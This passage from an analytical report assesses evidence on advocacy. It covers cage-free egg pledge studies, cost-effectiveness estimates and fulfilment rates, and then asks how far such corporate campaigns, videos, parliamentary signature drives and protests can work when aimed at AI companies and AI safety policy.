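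A pledge helps hens only if it changes how farmers house them. In their study for Rethink Priorities, Mendez and Peacock tested whether pledges do this. For each of 44 countries in each year from 2006 to 2018, they recorded the share of hens in cage-free housing, the number of pledges made so far, whether a law against cages was in force, and how many birds avian influenza had killed. The housing figures came from governments and an egg industry association, and the pledges came from Chicken Watch, a database that advocacy groups fill in. The main analysis leaves out Germany, which imports many of its eggs, because a German pledge could reduce the use of cages in another country.

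Comparing countries directly would be misleading. Suppose one country has 5, 10 and 15 pledges in three successive years, and 40%, 41% and 42% of its hens are cage-free. Another has no pledges and stays at 10%. On average, the first country has ten more pledges and its cage-free share is 31 percentage points higher, which looks like 3.1 points per pledge. But most of that gap was already there in the first year. Within the first country, ten more pledges went with a rise of only two points, or 0.2 points per pledge.

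Mendez and Peacock separated the two comparisons with a correlated random effects model, which includes each country's average number of pledges over the whole period alongside the number in each year. The average accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as greater concern for animals. The yearly figures can then show whether cage-free housing grows as a country's pledges accumulate. Other terms account for trends that all the countries share.

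Within a country, each additional pledge raised the share of hens in cage-free housing by 0.035 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.06. That sounds tiny, but companies make many pledges and countries have many hens. In 2017, 16 food businesses made pledges that covered Canada, which had about 26.2 million hens:

16 pledges × 0.035 points = 0.56 points

0.56% of 26.2 million hens ≈ 147,000 hens

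At the lower and upper ends of the interval, the same pledges would move about 42,000 and 251,000 hens. The calculation also applies an average for 44 countries to Canada, where a typical pledge may cover more or fewer hens.

The estimate depends on the form of the model. Mendez and Peacock ran versions with a curved relationship and versions with a straight line. They preferred the curve because a share cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and because the curve fitted the data better by most of their checks.

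| Model | Effect of one more pledge | Effect of a law against cages |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, curved | 0.035 points | 0.04 points, not significant |
| Curved, adjusted for missing years | 0.028 points | 0.14 points, not significant |
| Straight line | 0.014 points, not significant | 5.2 points, significant |

If the model uses a straight line, the estimated effect of a pledge falls by more than half, and laws show a clear effect instead of pledges. Mendez and Peacock have good reasons for their choice of model and place "moderate confidence" in the result. A funder choosing between corporate and legislative campaigns should put less weight on it, because the comparison between pledges and laws changes most from model to model.

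Changes in housing could also cause pledges, since companies may pledge because cage-free eggs have become easier to buy. To test for this, Mendez and Peacock used pressure campaigns as an instrument, much as other researchers use rain to study protests. Campaigns predict pledges, and they target food brands rather than farmers, so in principle they affect housing only through pledges. Mendez and Peacock predicted each country's pledges from its campaigns, then checked whether the unexplained part of the pledges had its own relationship with housing, which would be a sign of feedback. They found no significant relationship and left the instrument out of the main estimate.

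This test is only mildly reassuring. With the instrument, the effect of pledges was not significant either, so the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect feedback. The instrument also fails if advocates choose to campaign where cage-free farming is already growing.

Several other assumptions could fail:

- **Changes within a country.** The model doesn't remove changes specific to one country. If Polish shoppers became more concerned about hens in 2016, their concern could have prompted both pledges and new barns. The study also has no data on the extra price of cage-free eggs, which could encourage farmers to convert without any pledge.
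- **The timing of laws.** The model counts a law from the year it takes effect, but farmers may convert their barns in advance. It could wrongly attribute some of that early change to pledges.
- **The size of companies.** A pledge from a small hotel group counts as much as one from Walmart. Mendez and Peacock think this pushes the estimate towards zero.
- **The end date.** Many pledges had deadlines between 2020 and 2025, so data that end in 2018 miss much of their effect.

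The US provides a rough check on the estimate. It had about 416 pledges by 2018, which at 0.035 points each would add up to 14.6 points. In an earlier US model, which Mendez and Peacock cite, Sarek attributed only 2.1 to 10 points to pledges between 2005 and 2018. This doesn't refute the estimate, since an average effect may not hold for hundreds of pledges at once, but it is a reason not to multiply the estimate by very large numbers.

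### What a dollar buys

Cost-effectiveness models try to go all the way from a donation to a hen. The best-known is by Saulius Šimčikas (2019), in *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, also for Rethink Priorities. It covers campaigns by all charities in all countries from 2005 to 2018, for both laying hens and broilers (chickens raised for meat). For hens, the formula is:

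hen-years per dollar = hens covered × share of pledges kept × years of impact ÷ cost

A hen-year is one year of one hen's life spent in cage-free housing instead of a cage. Šimčikas gave each input a subjective 90% range, based partly on data and partly on judgement. The last column of the table shows how the result changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay at middle values of 315 million hens, 66%, 15 years and $60 million. With all four at those values, the result is about 52 hen-years per dollar.

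| Input | Range | Hen-years per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Hens covered that would otherwise be caged | 240–390 million | 40–64 |
| Share of those hens that companies will actually move | 48–84% | 38–66 |
| Years of impact | 4–36 | 14–125 |
| Cost of the cage-free campaigns | $36–84 million | 37–87 |

Varying only the years of impact produces a range almost as wide as the published one. This input is also the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how long companies would have kept buying caged eggs without the campaigns. A law could have banned cages anyway, a company could go bankrupt or return to caged eggs, and people could stop eating eggs. In 2016, Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy assumed five years, which gives about 17 hen-years per dollar when the other inputs are held at their middle values. He considered this very conservative. As late as March 2015, a coalition backed by McDonald's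 issued a report that largely endorsed enriched cages, so without the campaigns the industry might never have gone cage-free.

The estimate for broilers depends most on the share of pledges that companies keep. Šimčikas put this share between 1% and 94%, with an average of 24%. The range is so wide because the pledges were new and nobody had tracked them. The resulting estimate was 0.2 to 90 broiler-years per dollar. The published range of 9 to 120 chicken-years per dollar combines broilers and laying hens, but Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?* mistakenly quotes it as a range of hen-years.

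Šimčikas also calculated a worst case. If every input for hens takes its least favourable value, a dollar still buys 5.5 hen-years. If the broiler campaigns also cost as much as they plausibly could and help no chickens, the figure falls to 3.7. Adding the cost of US ballot initiatives and lobbying, along with Animal Charity Evaluators' budget, lowers it to 2.7, and adding a further $200 million spent on making companies comply lowers it to 1.25. Even this worst case depends on the assumptions that the campaigns caused the pledges and that cage-free housing is better for hens.

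The Humane League estimated that each dollar it spent on cage-free campaigns from 2015 to 2024 spared about two hens from cages. For each company whose pledge it had worked on, it multiplied the number of hens the pledge covered by the share of the company's eggs it could verify as cage-free. It reduced the total to allow for the work of other groups, then divided it by what it had spent on winning and enforcing the pledges.

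The figure looks much lower than Šimčikas's mainly because The Humane League counts hens rather than hen-years. If the change lasts 15 years, two hens become 30 hen-years, which is well inside Šimčikas's range. The Humane League also believes that hens have almost no chance of leaving cages without advocacy. This assumption is more generous to advocacy than Šimčikas's, but it has little effect on a figure that leaves out time.

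The Humane League published the formula but not the data. It said that people who reviewed the figures tended to draw wrong conclusions about single years, because a campaign's costs come well before its results. That is a real problem, but a written warning could have prevented much of it. Without the data, outsiders cannot check how much credit the charity gave itself. If it claimed half the credit for shared victories and a quarter would have been fairer, the estimate would fall from two hens per dollar to one.

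### How many pledges companies kept

The campaigners' own progress reports looked excellent until recently. Betts (2025) and Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (2025) reported that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. The figure came from the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal groups.

More than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, had a 2025 deadline. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025, according to Faunalytics. The rate for the 2025 pledges alone must be much lower, about 30% if roughly 1,200 pledges were due earlier and companies kept 93% of those. The companies that chose early deadlines were probably the most willing or had the least to change, so their record was a poor predictor of how the others would do.

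These rates also count companies rather than hens, as a commenter pointed out to Betts. Suppose nine hotel groups keep their pledges and a supermarket chain does not. If each hotel group uses the eggs of 10,000 hens and the supermarket chain uses the eggs of five million, the fulfilment rate is 90%, but fewer than 2% of the hens have left their cages.

This is close to what happened in the US, where supermarkets sell more than half of all eggs. Walmart and Kroger announced well before the deadline that they would miss it, and only 20% of the eggs at Walmart's US stores were cage-free in its 2022 financial year, according to WATTAgNet, an egg industry news site. By September 2026, The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* was accusing six global brands, including Unilever, of abandoning their pledges. Unilever had been one of the first companies to promise to go fully cage-free.

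Even so, Bollard and Buckland report that the share of hens kept cage-free rose over the decade to mid-2025, from about 13% to 45% in the US, from about 44% to 62% in Europe and from about 50% to 82% in Britain. Faunalytics gives a lower US starting point, 6% in 2015. The US share had reached roughly 48% by March 2026, according to Vox.

In 2019, Šimčikas estimated that 62% to 80% of US hens would have to be cage-free for companies to keep all their pledges, and that 18% to 26% would be cage-free without any corporate campaigns. Using the midpoints, 48% is a little over halfway from the share expected without campaigns to the share needed to keep every pledge. That is within the range Šimčikas predicted, but more states have since banned caged eggs, so the pledges probably account for less of the increase. Šimčikas also cites a survey of 31 egg producers, who on average expected 43% of eggs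 to be cage-free in 2025. Their forecast was far more accurate than one that assumed companies would keep every pledge.

Kroger blames weak demand for its slow progress toward cage-free eggs, but sells only cage-free eggs in the seven states that require it. In mid-2025, a Target in Chicago charged $4.69 for its cheapest dozen cage-free eggs and $2.99 for caged ones, although cage-free eggs cost only about 19 cents more per dozen to produce than caged ones. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Bollard and Buckland concede that state laws may account for most of the progress made by companies that broke their pledges.

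Pledges on broilers have gone much worse. The Better Chicken Commitment asks companies for five changes, including more space, slower-growing breeds and outside audits. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled 6% of the pledges due by the end of 2025, and 76% of the companies with these deadlines had not publicly reported any progress. The broiler campaigns are newer than the cage-free ones, but the changes they ask for are also more expensive and harder to check.

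### The case for campaigning against AI companies

*Corporate campaigns work* (Harris, August 2023) argued that AI safety advocates should copy these campaigns. By then, companies had kept 88% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2022. Harris also gave examples from other movements, such as campaigns that disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections and pressure on Starbucks to sell Fair Trade coffee. AI safety had expert research groups and protest groups such as PauseAI, but Harris thought it lacked organisations between the two, with permanent staff who would put steady pressure on particular companies, starting with friendly meetings and becoming confrontational if necessary.

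Tyler Johnston, who had just left The Humane League's corporate campaigns to explore this idea, agreed about the gap but doubted that the method would transfer. Johnston thought from experience that a company usually gives in when resisting a campaign would hurt it more than agreeing.

If a restaurant chain buys a million dozen eggs a year and its suppliers pass on the additional 19 cents a dozen, going cage-free costs it $190,000 a year. A campaign that threatens to cost it $300,000 a year in lost sales and staff time gives it a good reason to agree. But if an AI developer expects a three-month delay to cost it $1 billion in lost customers, a campaign of the same size gives it almost no reason to wait. Johnston worried that the cost of falling behind in a race to build a transformative technology may have no clear upper limit.

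Harris replied that advocates could look for more vulnerable targets. Evidence from the anti-abortion movement suggested that boycotting everything a company sells may work better than boycotting one type of product. Microsoft, which sells many other things, might therefore be easier to pressure over its chatbot than OpenAI. A broader boycott makes it more expensive for the company to resist the campaign, but a pause would still cost it just as much.

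Johnston also pointed out that AI campaigners had few specific requests to make. A company can't promise an external audit until someone has decided who conducts it, what it tests and which models it covers. Companies like vague promises because nobody can prove they were broken. Animal advocates once solved a similar problem by asking companies to commit to using whichever chicken breeds a named certifier would later approve, after further research. Johnston wanted a trusted certifier for AI so that companies could commit to tests that did not yet exist.

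Johnston later founded The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises. One of its cases resembles the monitoring of an egg pledge. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies, including xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and said it would publish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project drew attention to the missed deadline in May, and xAI published its framework in August. The pressure may have helped, but xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, which calls for such a framework.

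Consumers have also tried boycotts. In early 2026, the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, mainly over OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration. Even a successful boycott on those grounds would not show that customers will leave a company over safety. Cancellations are also hard to attribute to the campaign, because people switch chatbots when a competitor releases a better one.

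### What AI companies' promises have been worth

AI companies have made many voluntary promises, often to governments rather than campaigners. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on eight commitments, using only what the companies had made public. The companies earned just over half of the available points on average, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

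All 16 companies would be successes by a simple count of pledges. The grades are more informative, but they measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company may protect its model weights well but say little about how, since details could help thieves, and another may publish an impressive policy that its engineers ignore. An egg campaigner can check with a supplier, but outsiders have few ways to check what happens inside an AI company.

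A company can also withdraw a promise before anyone can test it. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, the kind of promise a pause campaigner might have sought. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A study that counted pledges in 2025 would have recorded a success, much as a 2018 study would have counted Walmart's cage-free pledge.

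Walmart's failure was obvious because it had a date by which all its eggs had to be cage-free. The Anthropic case is different because a promise to pause if a model becomes too dangerous has no date, and the company itself usually judges whether the condition has been met. Years without a pause could mean that the condition never arose or that the company judged it too leniently.

### Where the parallel breaks down

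Thousands of companies buy eggs, so animal advocates can make progress one company at a time. If one restaurant chain refuses, they can turn to another and come back later. Each company that complies can spare some hens even if its competitors do nothing. But if three of five leading AI developers paused, the other two could still build the system that campaigners fear, and might gain customers and staff from those that had paused. A company can therefore argue, sometimes sincerely, that pausing alone would badly hurt its business without making anyone safer.

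There are too few AI developers for researchers to repeat a study like Mendez and Peacock's. They would have to rely on case studies, in which a new law or a rival's product launch can explain a company's decision just as well as a campaign can.

Corporate campaigns are more promising for smaller requests, such as publishing test results or reporting incidents by a fixed date. A developer gives up far less by agreeing to these than by agreeing to a pause, so a campaign has a better chance of making refusal worse for the company than agreement. Outsiders can also see whether the company has published anything, though they would still need to check that the results were accurate and that the company acted on them.

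## Counting outputs and comparing with past campaigns

AI safety groups have run few of the trials and panel surveys that animal advocates use. They and their donors mostly judge advocacy by counting outputs, such as minutes of video or politicians' signatures, or by comparing it with past campaigns. These methods are cheap, and donors can use them to check whether a group is busy and well organised, but they are much less useful for estimating what would have happened without the group.

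### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Animal charities can compare campaigns by chicken-years per dollar, but AI safety has no accepted unit of this kind. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed one for videos:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the importance of the audience. A person chosen at random from the world counts as 1, and a head of state would score far higher. Qf is how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has long made YouTube videos about AI safety. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the evaluator agrees with the message. A donor who most wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and thinks a call for a pause is half as valuable, would give a video calling for a pause a Qm of 0.5.

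For Miles's own channel, Abramovitch and Austin estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing and a cost of $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years. They gave the audience a Qa of 12 and left the other two weights at 1:

31.6 million minutes ÷ $1 million = 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar

31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 379 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar

By their estimate, a Super Bowl advert buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, or 24 after a weight of 3 for its mostly American audience. Miles's channel does about 16 times better, because it gets four times as many minutes per dollar and its audience has four times the weight. Its weight of 12 comes largely from asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of the videos.

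Miles replied that the estimate was far too low because the channel's own records showed more viewing time, the grants came to only about $300,000, and it left out videos he had made for another channel, Computerphile.

| Minutes watched | Cost | Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (original estimate) | $1 million | 379 |
| 46.4 million (channel records) | $1 million | 557 |
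| 46.4 million | $300,000 | 1,856 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $300,000 | 5,747 |

The last figure is 15 times the first. It is probably too generous, because it ignores Miles's unpaid time and whatever Computerphile spent. Minutes and dollars are still the most objective parts of the formula, and people disagree just as widely about the weights. Abramovitch and Austin gave Michaël Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall weight of 0.2, while Trazzi gave it 2.7.

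The formula also treats every minute as equally valuable. An hour-long video that four million people watch to the end would score 240 million minutes, compared with 200 million for a two-minute video that 100 million people finish. Jeff Kaufman, commenting on the estimate, would prefer the two-minute video, since a good introduction puts the most important points first. Michael Dickens, who wrote the review of protest studies, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, while Miles's channel got 7. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a video of under a minute. Neither side had data on what viewers did afterwards.

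### From watching to acting

Another commenter, Lucia, objected that the estimate measures consumption, not impact, and suggested tracking what viewers did next. Trazzi (2025) made a similar case in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, with an example. Siliconversations, a small channel, released a video devoted to getting viewers to email their representatives using a tool ControlAI built. The video had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views.

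ControlAI also worked with a much larger channel, Rational Animations, on a video that reached 1.4 million views. At the small channel's rate of emails per view, it would have produced 35,000 emails. Trazzi believes, from talking to people at both organisations, that it produced many fewer emails than the small channel's video, which would mean fewer than one per 700 views. A ranking by minutes watched would probably have put the Rational Animations video far ahead.

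Trazzi therefore proposed replacing minutes with views and multiplying them by the share of viewers who take the requested action. This is an improvement, but it favours requests that people can fulfil at once. Someone who changes career three years after first seeing a Miles video would not be counted. The formula also counts in full any emails that people would have sent anyway, although such emails are less likely when a video has a tracked link and a simple request.

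The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in newspapers, tries to count how many people change their minds. Its founder, Otto, reported in reply to Abramovitch and Austin that surveys had found a lasting "conversion rate" of 22%, meaning the share of people who changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing its material. The group estimates that it has converted about 1.8 million people. At 22%, that requires about 8.2 million readers, a number based mostly on newspapers' circulation. Otto concedes that the figure may be too high. If only one in five of those people read the article, the number of conversions falls to about 360,000, and it falls further if they read less carefully than survey participants.

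### ControlAI's signatures

The most detailed assessment of any AI safety campaign covers ControlAI's work in the UK Parliament. In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most resource-efficient they had found. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. Both writers disclosed all this and invited criticism of their work.

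ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it began approaching politicians in December 2024. About three of its staff worked on outreach to UK politicians. Sixteen months later, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed its statement, up from just over 110 in March. Ninety-three sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% signed afterwards.

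That rate is high for a subject that most politicians had never discussed, but it is not the causal effect of a meeting. If 30% of the politicians who accepted a meeting would have signed after only reading a letter, then the meetings raised the share who signed by 18.5 percentage points, and ControlAI could have won most of those signatures by sending letters.

The assessment contains a hint that some politicians sign without being briefed. If ControlAI held 160 meetings, each with a different politician who had not yet signed, a signing rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so must have come some other way. ControlAI attributes five to ten of them to emails from the public. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that by July 2026 ControlAI also had help from Luciana Berger, a well-connected former Labour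 MP who now sits in the Lords and was leading the effort. Politicians who sign because a colleague asked them to may never need a briefing.

ControlAI also cannot expect 48.5% of the remaining politicians to sign if it meets them, because the most receptive politicians probably accepted meetings first. To estimate the effect of a meeting, ControlAI would have to compare politicians it invited with similar ones it had not yet invited. It could do this by randomising which politicians it invites first.

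The emails can also be converted into an estimated number of signatures. ControlAI's UK subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, or between 1,000 and 2,000 for each new signatory. At that rate, the 2,000 emails from the Siliconversations video would have won one or two signatures.

### Eight well-known campaigns

The eight comparison campaigns include Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began calling for a climate law in 2005, and the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on membership of the European Union. lgonza considers Zero Hour, a small group that has promoted a climate and nature bill since 2020, the closest match to ControlAI. Some of the others are hard to compare, such as Greenpeace's campaign, which collected promises from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign's, which collected them from local councillors.

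Even among campaigns aimed at Parliament, ControlAI's rank depends on whom one counts.

| Campaign | All signatories per month | MPs per month | Signatories per year of parliamentary staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 7.8 | about 2.9 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 3.7 | 2.9 | 30 |
| People's Pledge | 7.3 | 7.3 | 22 |
| Big Ask | 9.8 | 9.8 | 8 |

The last column uses the middle of each estimated range of staff. ControlAI recruited politicians twice as fast as Zero Hour if peers and devolved politicians are counted, but no faster if only MPs are. The two are level when staff time is taken into account. That is still a good result for ControlAI, because politicians already knew about climate change when Zero Hour started, whereas only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI began. However, AI became much more prominent over those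 16 months, so any campaign about it would probably have found recruiting easier by the end.

The campaigns also asked for different things. Signing the Big Ask's parliamentary motion committed an MP to little, as lgonza points out. ControlAI's statement is rated as a demanding request, on a par with backing Zero Hour's bill. MPs who sign it declare that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, which is bold for a politician, but they ask the government to deliver binding regulation it had already promised. An MP could sign without supporting a ban or a pause.

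lgonza describes all eight campaigns as "well known and relatively successful". In one respect this makes the comparison harder on ControlAI, which has to keep up with the best. It also leaves out any small, quick campaign that people have since forgotten, and those are the likeliest rivals for a claim about efficiency. A campaign of three people that collected 100 signatures in a year and then collapsed would have beaten ControlAI on staff time without ever making the list.

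Leaving out failed campaigns is an even bigger problem when judging whether signatures help change the law. The Big Ask collected signatures from 412 MPs and got its law in 2008, but one success can't show whether signatures generally help. To find out, a researcher would need to list all campaigns that sought signatures over some period, including the failures, and check whether those with more signatures changed the law more often.

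### What the signatures led to

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled amendment NC12 to a cybersecurity bill, with 11 other MPs as co-sponsors. The amendment would have let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI says it advised on the amendment, which lgonza presents as evidence that signatures were leading to parliamentary action.

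The Commons finished with the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that MPs voted on and rejected that day. NC12 was not among them, and the bill passed its third reading without a vote.

On 8 September, Sobel went further and introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that it was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them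 so little time.

The September letter is stronger evidence than the statement. It calls for a ban, which the statement did not, and it still drew 70 signatories, compared with the 93 Westminster signatories ControlAI had in May. So many politicians will back the stricter demand in public. None of this has yet changed what AI companies are allowed to do in Britain.

ControlAI also competes with the industry and its supporters for ministers' attention. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI that ministers held with them between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers and peers, who are easier to meet but have less power to act.

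### PauseAI's account of its record

PauseAI argues that politicians need pressure from voters as well as briefings. In mid-2026, when PauseAI had enough money to last until October, da Rui and Fournes described its record. Eight members of the European Parliament attended its Brussels conference. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested at the conference that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could restrict development beyond certain levels of capability. The German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and got 152 professors to sign a call for red lines. Twelve chapters ran a joint campaign around an AI summit in India, and supporters sent thousands of emails to politicians in 14 countries. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer.

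PauseAI did all this on less than $600,000 in three years, which da Rui and Fournes offer as evidence of efficiency. That figure leaves out most of the labour. Maxime Fournes worked full-time without pay for two years, and other volunteers also worked full-time. Abramovitch and Austin valued Miles's time at $100,000 a year. At that rate, Fournes's two years would add $200,000, a third of the $600,000. Unpaid work makes a donor's money go further, but those volunteers could have been doing something else about AI risk.

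Until early 2026, PauseAI could not count how many people took part in its campaigns. It now has an email tool that records participation, and it is setting up a database to log politicians' replies. The replies will be more useful than the number of emails, especially if chapters record each politician's position beforehand.

Some people in AI safety doubt that a movement is worth building, because public opinion has little leverage over a decision like a pause. da Rui and Fournes reply that this is true of unorganised opinion, and that PauseAI exists to organise it. A politician who privately agrees with the campaigners gains nothing by acting alone and may look foolish if the danger proves exaggerated. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money along with everyone else but not if they lose it alone. Once many voters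 are visibly and persistently worried, a politician can act with less risk. On this view, the wording of a constituent's letter hardly matters, because a politician reads the letter as a sign that the sender may remember the issue at the next election.

The argument is plausible, and it explains how 70% of Americans could want a pause without getting one. But the evidence for it is thin, consisting mainly of MEP Saskia Bricmont's request for more public support, which can also be a polite way to decline, and theories about how movements work. Da Rui and Fournes themselves give a counterexample, the moratorium on human cloning, which governments agreed to without a strong public movement. They reply that companies and governments have much stronger reasons to pursue AI than cloning, so campaigners need more pressure to stop them. That may be right, but stronger incentives could also mean that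 even a large movement would fail.

### Protests against earlier technologies

In 2023, the researcher Charlie Harrison looked for evidence that past protests had stopped or slowed a technology. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the case of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe and surveyed six historians, but spent only a few hours on each of the other cases. Harrison disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

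European opinion turned against GM crops quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the EU had approved, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients after campaigns by groups such as Friends of the Earth. By 1999, the EU had in effect stopped approving new crops. Harrison found no protests in this period that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups got attention with stunts, such as dressing as superheroes and occupying the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto.

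The campaign against GM crops is encouraging for AI campaigners because small protests preceded a large change in policy, even though the industry was profitable and GM crops had not caused a disaster. But other conditions helped the protesters. The outbreak of mad cow disease in 1996 frightened Europeans about food in general, and newspapers became more hostile to GM crops at about the same time as campaigners became more active. Green parties sat in several governments, and individual countries could impose their own bans. Shoppers also gained little from GM food, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI every week.

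In 2023, Harrison thought the main obstacle for AI protesters was the lack of political allies who wanted a pause. That has changed somewhat, now that legislators in London and Washington have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but neither government supports one.

For each case, Harrison estimated the influence of protest as the probability of the outcome with protests minus the probability without them. If Europe had a 60% chance of a moratorium with protests and a 20% chance without, the protests' influence was 40 percentage points.

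| Outcome | Influence of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tougher UK climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancelled test of solar geoengineering equipment in Sweden | 30–60 |
| European moratorium on new GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| First bans on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
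| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden ending its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

An earlier definition subtracted the probability without protests from 100%, as if the protests had made the outcome certain. Harrison changed it after a reader pointed out the mistake. The ranges are still one person's judgement, formed in most cases after an afternoon's reading. They are useful mainly because they separate whether protesters got what they wanted from whether they made that outcome more likely, which campaigners often confuse.

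Several readers objected that Europe had overregulated GM crops, which scientists consider safe, and Harrison agreed. Researchers can still learn what makes protest effective from a movement with a mistaken goal, but a donor choosing what to fund also has to judge the goal.

### Cases chosen because they succeeded

Harrison searched for technologies that people had restrained and that had attracted protests. This kind of search can refute the claim that nobody has ever stopped a profitable technology, since that takes only one example, but it is a poor way to estimate how often protest works or what makes it work.

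In a hypothetical set of 100 movements against new technologies, ten succeeded. A shocking event, such as an accident, occurred in nine of the ten successes and 81 of the 90 failures. The success rate was therefore 10% with or without a shocking event, so the event made no difference. A researcher who studied only the successes would wrongly conclude that a shocking event was close to essential.

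Missing cases can make past campaigns look either more or less successful than they were. One reader suggested that people overlook quick successes because the technology later seems to have been doomed anyway, but remember failed protests because they drag on for years. A researcher could address both biases by listing every organised attempt to stop a technology in some period before looking up how each ended.

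Comparing a success with a similar failure takes less work. After the Fukushima meltdown of 2011, people protested against nuclear power in many countries. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France decided to invest more. Both countries had seen the same accident, so it alone cannot explain Germany's decision. A more plausible explanation is the strength of the German Greens, who were threatening Angela Merkel's party in state elections. A researcher could check whether other countries with strong Green parties also gave up nuclear power.

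### Checking each step of the story

Researchers who have only one case can still test a causal claim by process tracing. They write down what should have happened at each step if the claim is true, and what should have happened if a rival explanation is true. Then they look for documents and witness accounts that support one explanation over the other.

The order of events can sometimes show that a particular action by campaigners did not cause a decision. In September 2011, British researchers postponed SPICE, an experiment to test equipment for spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Campaigners published an open letter against it later that day, and more than 50 organisations eventually signed. The letter cannot have caused the postponement, although the researchers had acted partly because they expected opposition. They cancelled the experiment the following April, which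 the lead scientist blamed on a conflict of interest over a patent.

The Swedish test in the table passes the same check. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, published a letter demanding that the test be cancelled, and Harvard University's advisory committee put it on hold about a month later. The timing is consistent with the letter having caused the delay, but also with other causes. Minutes of the committee's discussion would be much better evidence.

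Someone could trace a PauseAI campaign in this way. In 2025 its UK chapter organised an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, complaining about the company's safety commitments. da Rui and Fournes note that Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, but gave it early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. If Google had agreed to give that access before the letter appeared, the letter did not cause the decision. The letter very probably mattered if someone at Google sent an internal message the following week recommending early access because of the politicians who signed.

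The strength of such evidence depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the letter changed Google's decision, a 20% chance of finding such a message if it did, and a 1% chance if it didn't. Finding the message would raise the 30% estimate to about 90%. Failing to find it would lower the estimate only to about 26%, since most decisions leave no such record. Outsiders will seldom see a company's messages, but they can interview former staff, and they can often get government papers through freedom of information laws.

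For NC12, the first steps are easy to confirm. Sobel was a ControlAI supporter, and ControlAI helped draft the amendment, so ControlAI very likely contributed to its existence. If the amendment had influenced policy, we would expect a minister to have responded to it or the government to have offered something similar. A researcher could look for either in the debate record and in interviews with officials. Politicians who refused to meet ControlAI would also be worth interviewing, because they have less reason to flatter it.

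### How funders decide

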